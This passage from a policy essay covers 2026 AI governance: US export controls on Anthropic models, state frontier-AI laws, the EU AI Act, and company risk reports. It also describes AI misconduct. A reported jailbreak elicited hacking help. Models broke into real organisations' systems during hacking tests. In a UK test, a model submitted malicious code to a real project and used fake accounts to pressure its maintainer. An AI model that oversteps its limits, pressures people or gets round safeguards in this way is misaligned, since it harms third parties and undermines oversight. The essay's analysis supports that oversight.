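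The department relented in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, Cyber Security News (2026) reports. By then more than 100 security researchers had objected that the ban was holding up defensive work. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back by 1 July. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to:

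- look for security risks in its models and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report any malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These terms are about as loose as the ones Kenya's central bank set for M-Pesa. They include no test that a model must pass, and the promise to cooperate on protocols for future models is very vague.

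### Why the government acted

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when it refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon. If so, the warning deserves some weight, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from a false alarm.

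Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats a further reason that an unnamed official gave Axios. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. This is the administration's best argument, because a tool that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders also need time to write and install fixes. If they get the tool a month early, they can fix many flaws before anyone else finds them.

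The argument supports a short delay, which is what happened. The executive order gave agencies until 2 July to issue new instructions on cyber defence and set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing flaws. The controls ended two days before that deadline. But Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises and a new assessment of the risk as his reasons for lifting them, so the timing may be a coincidence.

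Anthropic disputed the facts. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and it understood the jailbreak to consist of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to every company would more or less stop new releases.

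Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and a jailbreak that exposed minor flaws in one piece of code might expose serious ones in another. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is the better point because a tester could check it by giving both models the same code. If GPT-5.5 performed as well, withdrawing Fable 5 protected very little, since GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

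Some critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had been fighting the company since February and had tried to label it a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. This is evidence of ill will in the government, but it does not show that the Commerce Department acted on it. Two weeks later the administration also held back a model from OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, so the security concern was probably real. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

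### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

The department used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The government had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Formally, the June letter therefore imposed a licence requirement, but for exporting a model and not for releasing it.

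Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, suggests that the legal basis looks strained. The regulation the department cited deals with military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models served. The department also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits better but still leaves open whether Anthropic had exported anything.

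Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having sent it to that person's home country. A Fable 5 user receives only answers to her questions, not controlled technology or source code, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

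The government could reply that access amounts to a release because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse-engineering software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the code that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes the code that a computer runs. Access is therefore not a release just because someone could extract the technology with enough work. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the essay, because Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do extract its models' abilities through distillation.

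Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he was writing the day before the letter became public. He thought some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained the information needed to build hacking tools. That theory would justify banning those answers, but the letter named whole models. He also thought it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export, so he and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

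Other laws would not have worked much better for the department. It could have put the models themselves on the export control list, but the administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights. The president's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

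A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so the courts may never decide whether they were legal. The department would then keep a legally doubtful power that it has already used successfully once.

### The request OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Anthropic's partial reprieve. It had planned to give everyone access. According to OpenAI, it started instead with a few trusted partners at the government's request, and had shared their names with officials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report that the administration would approve customers case by case. Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

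OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026), but wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

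OpenAI could have refused, but the events of 12 June had made refusing riskier. The preview lasted 12 days, while Anthropic's models were unavailable for 18. A day of withdrawal also does more damage than a day of delay, because customers have begun to rely on the model. If it does three times as much, an 18-day withdrawal is as damaging as a 54-day delay, and a company would do better to accept a 12-day delay if it thought the chance of a forced withdrawal was above 22 per cent. The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". That is too strong for a company that thinks a forced withdrawal is unlikely, but no leading developer could have thought that in late June.

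### A framework that few people have read

The administration met the order's deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework covers tests of models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies got a preview and open-source developers were mostly left out.

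In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the White House AI framework. The organisations rarely agree on regulation. They include Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the free-market right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and procedure. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

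It is sensible to keep the government's hacking tests secret but make the review process public. If the government published the tests, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers would learn what officials worry about. Publishing how long a review takes, who decides, and what a company can do if it disagrees carries neither risk.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials involved. The two sides agreed that month on producing records, but the White House later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders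 still don't know which models the framework covers or whether participating companies may share models with foreign governments, two of the questions Conner (2026) lists in *The Many Open Questions*.

The public has also lost an older source of information, because the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testers in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

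### What the critics want instead

Opponents on the right and left object to much the same thing. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June post on a right-leaning think tank's website, complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company must do to get its model approved. The August framework may have since settled the matter for those allowed to read it. Transformer, a publication that thinks dangerous models probably do need government oversight, calls the June action the worst version of a licensing regime. Officials had no agreed threshold for danger and acted after customers had started using the model.

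Just Security goes further and argues that the leading companies may be content with informal power, because they have the access to shape it and smaller rivals do not. The warm early response from OpenAI's Sam Altman is consistent with that argument, but three weeks later his company complained about the GPT-5.6 preview, which is harder to square with it.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has no standard process for judging a model's risks and no proportionate remedy when it finds a problem. The June letter illustrates this. If the government was worried about one jailbreak, it could have issued a narrower order restricting Fable 5's work on code while Anthropic repaired the safeguard.

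Acting abruptly also does harm abroad. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew the lesson that "it is never a good idea to have one option", Axios reports. A foreign hospital or bank that builds on an American model now has to allow for the chance that Washington will switch it off.

### The pledge of 29 September

The administration's next step was gentler. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new term for AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls what is evidently the same agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

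Each company is to set up four layers of control. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any tendency to break into computer systems. A separate internal team checks that those controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

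Banks use a similar arrangement, and it is reasonable. It is weak as public oversight because, in Mascellino's description, the reports go to the board and none go to the government. The agreement also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but found that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

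### Compared with Kenya's letter

In both Nairobi in 2007 and Washington in 2026, a company sought consent from officials whose powers were unclear, though nearly all the other details differ.

| | Kenya, 2007 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | General mandate over payment systems, untested on companies that were not banks | No statute cited for the framework; export law for the June withdrawal |
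| Conditions | Four broad ones, in a letter to the company | Broad promises by Anthropic; framework unpublished |
| Data received | Monthly returns, records on request, regular meetings | Access to models for up to 30 days; Anthropic's reports of malicious activity |
| Rivals | Later applicants got letters on the same template | Controls on one company, a request to another; large developers saw the framework first |
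| Appeal | None in the letter | No enforceable rights under the order; a lawsuit against the export controls |
| Plan to legislate | A draft payments bill already existed | None in the order; the September pledge mentions possible laws |

The doubt about legal authority matters much more in the American case. Kenya's central bank treated its uncertain powers as a reason not to interfere, so Safaricom would have lost nothing by asking, even if a court had later ruled that the bank had no authority over mobile money. The Commerce Department, however, used uncertain powers to stop a business. If its reading of export law is wrong, Anthropic and its customers lost 18 days to an unlawful order, and an appeal that takes months would have come too late to prevent that loss.

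Kenyan officials also kept their reasoning private until a minister ordered an audit. But Safaricom had its conditions in writing before it launched, whereas Anthropic worked with the government on testing for weeks, launched, and only then learned that officials found the result unacceptable.

The Americans did better on data in one respect, because government testers in Washington could work with GPT-5.6 themselves, whereas Kenya's officials watched a demonstration and relied on a consultant. Hands-on testing builds oversight capacity faster than any monthly return. But a test before release measures what a model can do, not how people use it, which is what Kenya's returns recorded for millions of customers. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity would provide some information about use, but Lutnick obtained it from only one company, as a condition of lifting a ban.

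The treatment of rivals is the most worrying difference. Zain may have lost some weeks because the Kenyan central bank was inconsistent about who should apply. An American official who can hold back one company's best model while a competitor's stays on sale could decide which of them leads the market. The Center for American Progress imagines a president clearing a company in which his family has invested and blocking its rival. Nothing shows that this has happened, but without published criteria an outsider could not tell such a decision from an honest one. The system of trusted partners also suits companies that can admit customers one at a time, which a developer that publishes its weights cannot do because anyone can download them.

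The Commerce Department had more room for error than Kenya's central bank. By late 2008 the central bank could not have closed M-Pesa without cutting millions of people off from their money. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, but they could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor the same day, so the government could be wrong for 18 days without doing comparable harm. Such mistakes will do more harm as hospitals, banks and government offices build their work around particular models.

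Kenya's officials also intended an Act to replace their letter, which made their tolerance provisional. The American administration has no such intention for its arrangement. The intention guaranteed little in Kenya, where the Act took seven years to come into force, but it let Safaricom know what to prepare for. In Washington, members of Congress have been left to draft legislation, and several senators have had to write to the administration to ask what its framework contains.

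## California, New York, Illinois and the European Union: release first, then report

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by the time California, New York and Illinois had their own. All three states let a developer release a model without permission, as long as it publishes its safety plans and tells officials about serious incidents. The European Union imposes similar duties and has much stronger powers to enforce them. Kenya's monthly returns on mobile money rested on the same idea of letting a company operate while it reports to officials.

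California came first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), and supporters call it "trust but verify". Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design and disclose their own precautions, and officials check the disclosures.

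### Who reports, and how fast

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Every such developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, these are risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the law sets no particular standard for the disclosures. A company must explain whether and how it manages such risks, but it decides what counts as managing them well.

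Developers also send two kinds of information in confidence to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). One is a report of any "critical safety incident", due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The report can be brief. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

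Large developers also send summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. A release licence would not cover that use. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting an incident, 72 hours. It also creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's law gives Cal OES no comparable power to set standards for models.

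From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent firm every year to check that they comply. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, finds no such duty in California or New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws together amount to a national standard, because no leading developer will stay out of all three states. That standard could be short-lived, since the FRONTIER Act would override all three laws.

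Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required every provider of a new general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, guard the model against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

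The Commission has been able to fine providers only since August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
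|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Heavier duties for | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Models trained with over 10^25 operations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

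The American fines are small for the companies that would pay them. A developer that only just reaches the $500 million threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the European maximum would be 600 million euros. California's bill originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million, but late amendments cut this to $1 million, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

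### A hack that the law did not cover

The same amendments narrowed the reporting rules so that developers have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control of a model, only if it injures or kills somebody. They must report a model that deceives them to get around its controls even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

Within a year, a rogue AI hack involving OpenAI fell outside SB 53, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. The hack was most likely excluded because the law requires an injury, and a break-in to a computer system rarely hurts anyone physically. Leaving out many near misses was a poor choice, because they let a regulator learn with the least harm.

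Newsom went further in September 2026. Amid alarm over such incidents, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his office announced next steps towards "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This resembles test and learn, with reporting first and standards later. But the order was prompted by alarm over incidents the public already knew about, including at least one that the law had not required anyone to report.

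### What the first year showed

The public can read the companies' frameworks and transparency reports, but can't yet tell how many incidents they reported to Cal OES in 2026, because those filings are confidential and the law doesn't require an anonymised summary until January 2027. Even a published count would be hard to interpret. Zero reports could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that the companies' lawyers read the definition of an incident narrowly.

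In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine how California is implementing SB 53. They call the law a critical first step and argue that its main benefit is evidence for later policy. They also conclude that California still needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Verification would depend mostly on the first two. Several of the writers, including Singer, also worked on the 2025 report that proposed the approach, so the gaps they identify are stronger evidence than their approval.

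*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues, by contrast, write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify the industry's claims. The text of SB 53 fits the critics' account better. Cal OES receives documents, but the law does not let it enter a company's offices or test a model. The attorney general can sue over a false statement unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

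A bank can confirm the balance of M-Pesa's trust account, but it can't confirm a summary of a risk assessment. An official can check that the summary arrived and that it is consistent with the company's published framework, but then has to judge the argument itself.

That takes people who understand models. Cal OES is best known for dealing with fires, floods and earthquakes. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, has since joined Cal OES, while another co-author has gone to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the study and co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers as companies, is now at OpenAI. Three moves are weak evidence, but they suggest that the state is recruiting from the same small group as the companies it oversees, which can usually pay more.

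### Audits against a company's own promises

Illinois's audit answers part of the complaint about verification. But the auditor checks compliance with the company's own standards, a weakness that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains in *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer that promises ten tests for every model and runs nine would fail its audit, while one that promises two and runs both would pass. Companies that expect an audit therefore have a reason to promise less.

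Something like this may already have happened. Anthropic has a safety policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework" for California's law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, alleged that the framework is weaker than the policy and contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and added that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Both men can be right, because a company may sincerely want stricter rules for everyone and still decline to make its own plans enforceable while its competitors' are not.

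New York has the best tool for dealing with this, because its new office can write rules and could in principle set a minimum that every framework has to meet.

### Would a report reveal danger?

The best evidence comes from reports that go well beyond what the states require. Anthropic publishes a long risk report, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed parts of it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a stepwise argument about misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. It claims that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that known misbehaviour would do little harm, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from any remaining misalignment. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models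 recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

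The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited has to be made again for every new model. It will fail for the first model capable enough to be dangerous, which is when a regulator would most need the other safety arguments to be sound.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high, and a reviewer correctly reports "low" in 95 per cent of the cases where it is low. If the reviewer would detect 90 per cent of high-risk cases, a verdict of "low" reduces the chance of high risk to about 1 per cent. If the reviewer would detect only 40 per cent, the same verdict, worded identically in a filing, reduces it to between 6 and 7 per cent.

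METR (2026) had reached a similar position in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether Anthropic's models could automate research. The report relied partly on a small survey of Anthropic's staff. The survey's questions were coarse, and Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have rejected its conclusion. METR accepted it because of later evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model. An official in Sacramento who receives only a company's summary has less evidence than METR did, and no independent test results.

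Reviewers with more access could publish less of what they learned. The October reviewers had seen only the internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from their review. For a further review in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could act on such evidence without publishing it.

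Company reports do sometimes reveal danger, which is a point in favour of disclosure. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months of conversations with contractors, 133 million exchanges in all, and downgraded its verdict from February, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But nobody outside the company knew for most of a year. The late amendments to SB 53 had removed contractors from its protection for whistleblowers, though the contractors in these conversations may not have known that the filters were off.

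A company also has to notice an incident before it can report one. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

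The company was looking for such incidents but missed this one for seven months, and it surfaced because an outsider had asked for records. California's 15-day reporting deadline would not have helped even if the law had covered the break-in, because the clock starts only when the incident is discovered. The episode is the strongest argument here for letting officials demand raw records, as Kenya's central bank could under its 2007 letter.

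Cotra (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of verifying and auditing is premature given the state of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good scores on safety tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra is right about the hardest questions, but auditors could still check many easier ones, such as whether a filter was switched on or a test had an internet connection. The companies' own checks failed on these easier questions in 2026.

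### What government testers can examine and compel

Testing by the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation is voluntary, and the center has no power to block a model's release or make a developer hand the model over. The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation for access, because no statute gives it powers over them.

The British institute has nonetheless produced striking evidence by setting Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*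 (2026). In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

The institute published its account on 4 August and no longer leaves internet access on by default. The result reflects unusual conditions, since customers do not get the model without safeguards, but it is still better evidence of what the model will do than any written assurance. It also shows that a test can cause the harm it is meant to detect, so testers need containment as much as developers do.

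The European Commission's AI Office is the only one of the three that can compel providers to cooperate. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using the provider's interface or the source code. A panel of scientists can trigger such an investigation by warning of a systemic risk. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses access. These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, too recently to judge how well the office can use them.

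### Trials under a regulator's eye

The AI Act also requires every member state to set up or join at least one regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a new product for a limited time under a plan agreed with the regulator. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. At the end, the regulator writes a report on what the trial showed.

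The idea of a regulatory sandbox comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known one in 2016. In the first year it received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after they entered.

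Those findings show that sandboxes help firms. There is less evidence that regulators learn from them, and much of it comes from the regulators themselves. The clearest evidence would be a rule that a trial made possible, and Kenya has a plausible example. Its Capital Markets Authority let Pezesha test a platform through which investors lend to small businesses, then allowed it to continue with a letter of no objection. Rules for investment crowdfunding followed in 2022. The authority might have written them anyway, but it had first observed one such business closely, much as the central bank had with M-Pesa.

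A financial sandbox is safe because the regulator can cap the number of customers and the money at stake, and can end the trial by paying people back. The European sandboxes will mostly suit products that can be limited in similar ways, such as a hiring tool tried at one employer. They also give priority to small companies, while the developers of frontier models are among the largest companies in the world, so officials will probably learn a good deal about ordinary AI products and much less about frontier models.

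## When a trial beats a refusal: a simple model and its limits

A sandbox or other trial is worth running only if what officials learn outweighs the harm the trial does. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, first for dams and wilderness and, since 2023, for AI. Some conclude that society should wait, and others that it should start sooner. They disagree mainly about whether people can discover whether a technology is harmful without using it.

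### The value of waiting

Suppose a government can dam a valley this decade or next, and can never undo the dam. If it builds now, the dam earns 2 million dollars this decade. Next decade, the dam has a 70 per cent chance of earning 10 million and a 30 per cent chance of doing 20 million of damage by flooding plants with medical uses. That is an average gain of 1 million next decade (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20), so building now looks worth 3 million in all.

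If the government waits while botanists study the plants, it will build only in the good case. That is worth 7 million on average (0.7 × 10), so waiting is better even though it gives up ten years of income. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified this benefit of keeping a choice open, which economists call quasi-option value. Here that value is 6 million, the difference between waiting with the botanists' answer (7 million) and waiting without it (1 million).

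The benefit doesn't always justify waiting. If the dam earned 8 million in the first decade, building now would be worth 9 million. Arrow and Fisher argued that irreversibility reduces the benefits of going ahead but does not rule it out, in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote against a critic in *Quasi-Option Value*. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis adds that waiting helps only if there is an opportunity to learn more, so a government that waited without sending botanists would gain nothing.

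The botanists can study the valley while it is still dry, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. An oil company has to drill some wells to find out what lies under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for starting is stronger when learning depends on development in this way. But they think independent learning is usually the more relevant kind, because research can uncover most environmental costs. They also ask how much development the information requires, since drilling one well is a much smaller trial than drilling a hundred.

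### Forty years to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply independent learning to AI. In their model, an economy can move one sector at a time from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should adopt the new technology once

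yearly gain > chance of a disaster that year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if it cannot

In their example there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that had adopted the technology could not switch back, and the damage in a sector would be one to five times its output. By their formula, the chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

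Surprisingly, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. This is because damage grows with the technology's power and, in a sector that can't switch back, continues forever. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, yearly damage that starts at one unit and grows by 2.6 per cent a year is equivalent to losing about 71 units today (1 ÷ 0.014). If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the loss is 500 units (1 ÷ 0.002). The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nobody ever repairs the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth can justify faster adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

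They also assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used. But they acknowledge that early adoption may speed up learning, and leave experiments to later research.

### Learning that comes only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his two-period model, the chance of noticing a harm in the first period equals AI use as a share of full-scale use, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses the AI.

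Gans then compares this with learning in a laboratory. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best size of the first release. Here, an optimist expects the benefits to exceed the harm on average, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| | Release can be undone | Release cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows only through use | Larger | Smaller for an optimist, larger for a pessimist |
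| Harm can show in a laboratory | No change | Smaller for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Acemoglu and Lensman's model belongs in the bottom right cell, so much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. If release can be undone and only use reveals the harm, waiting has drawbacks but no benefits.

However, the model gives little support to small trials. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system is harmful, and that the harm would be 20 times the benefit. If a release at 5 per cent of full scale produces no bad news, Gans's formula lowers the chance of harm only to 9.5 per cent. Expansion is not worthwhile until that chance falls to 5 per cent, which would require a first release at 53 per cent of full scale with no bad news. When release can be undone, the best first release in the model is therefore always either full scale or none at all.

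Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. In his model, a partial release is best in some cases where release cannot be undone, but it need not be small. For example, if the chance of harm is 5 per cent and the model's two periods count equally, the best first release is half of full scale.

People can learn more from real trials than this formula implies. M-Pesa's small pilot quickly showed that people wanted to send each other money. Gans is more persuasive on the limits of laboratory tests, which can reveal a product's direct effects but may miss how people change their behaviour in response. No technical test of M-Pesa in 2006 would have revealed that lenders would one day text borrowers' relatives.

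### Testing, approval and liability

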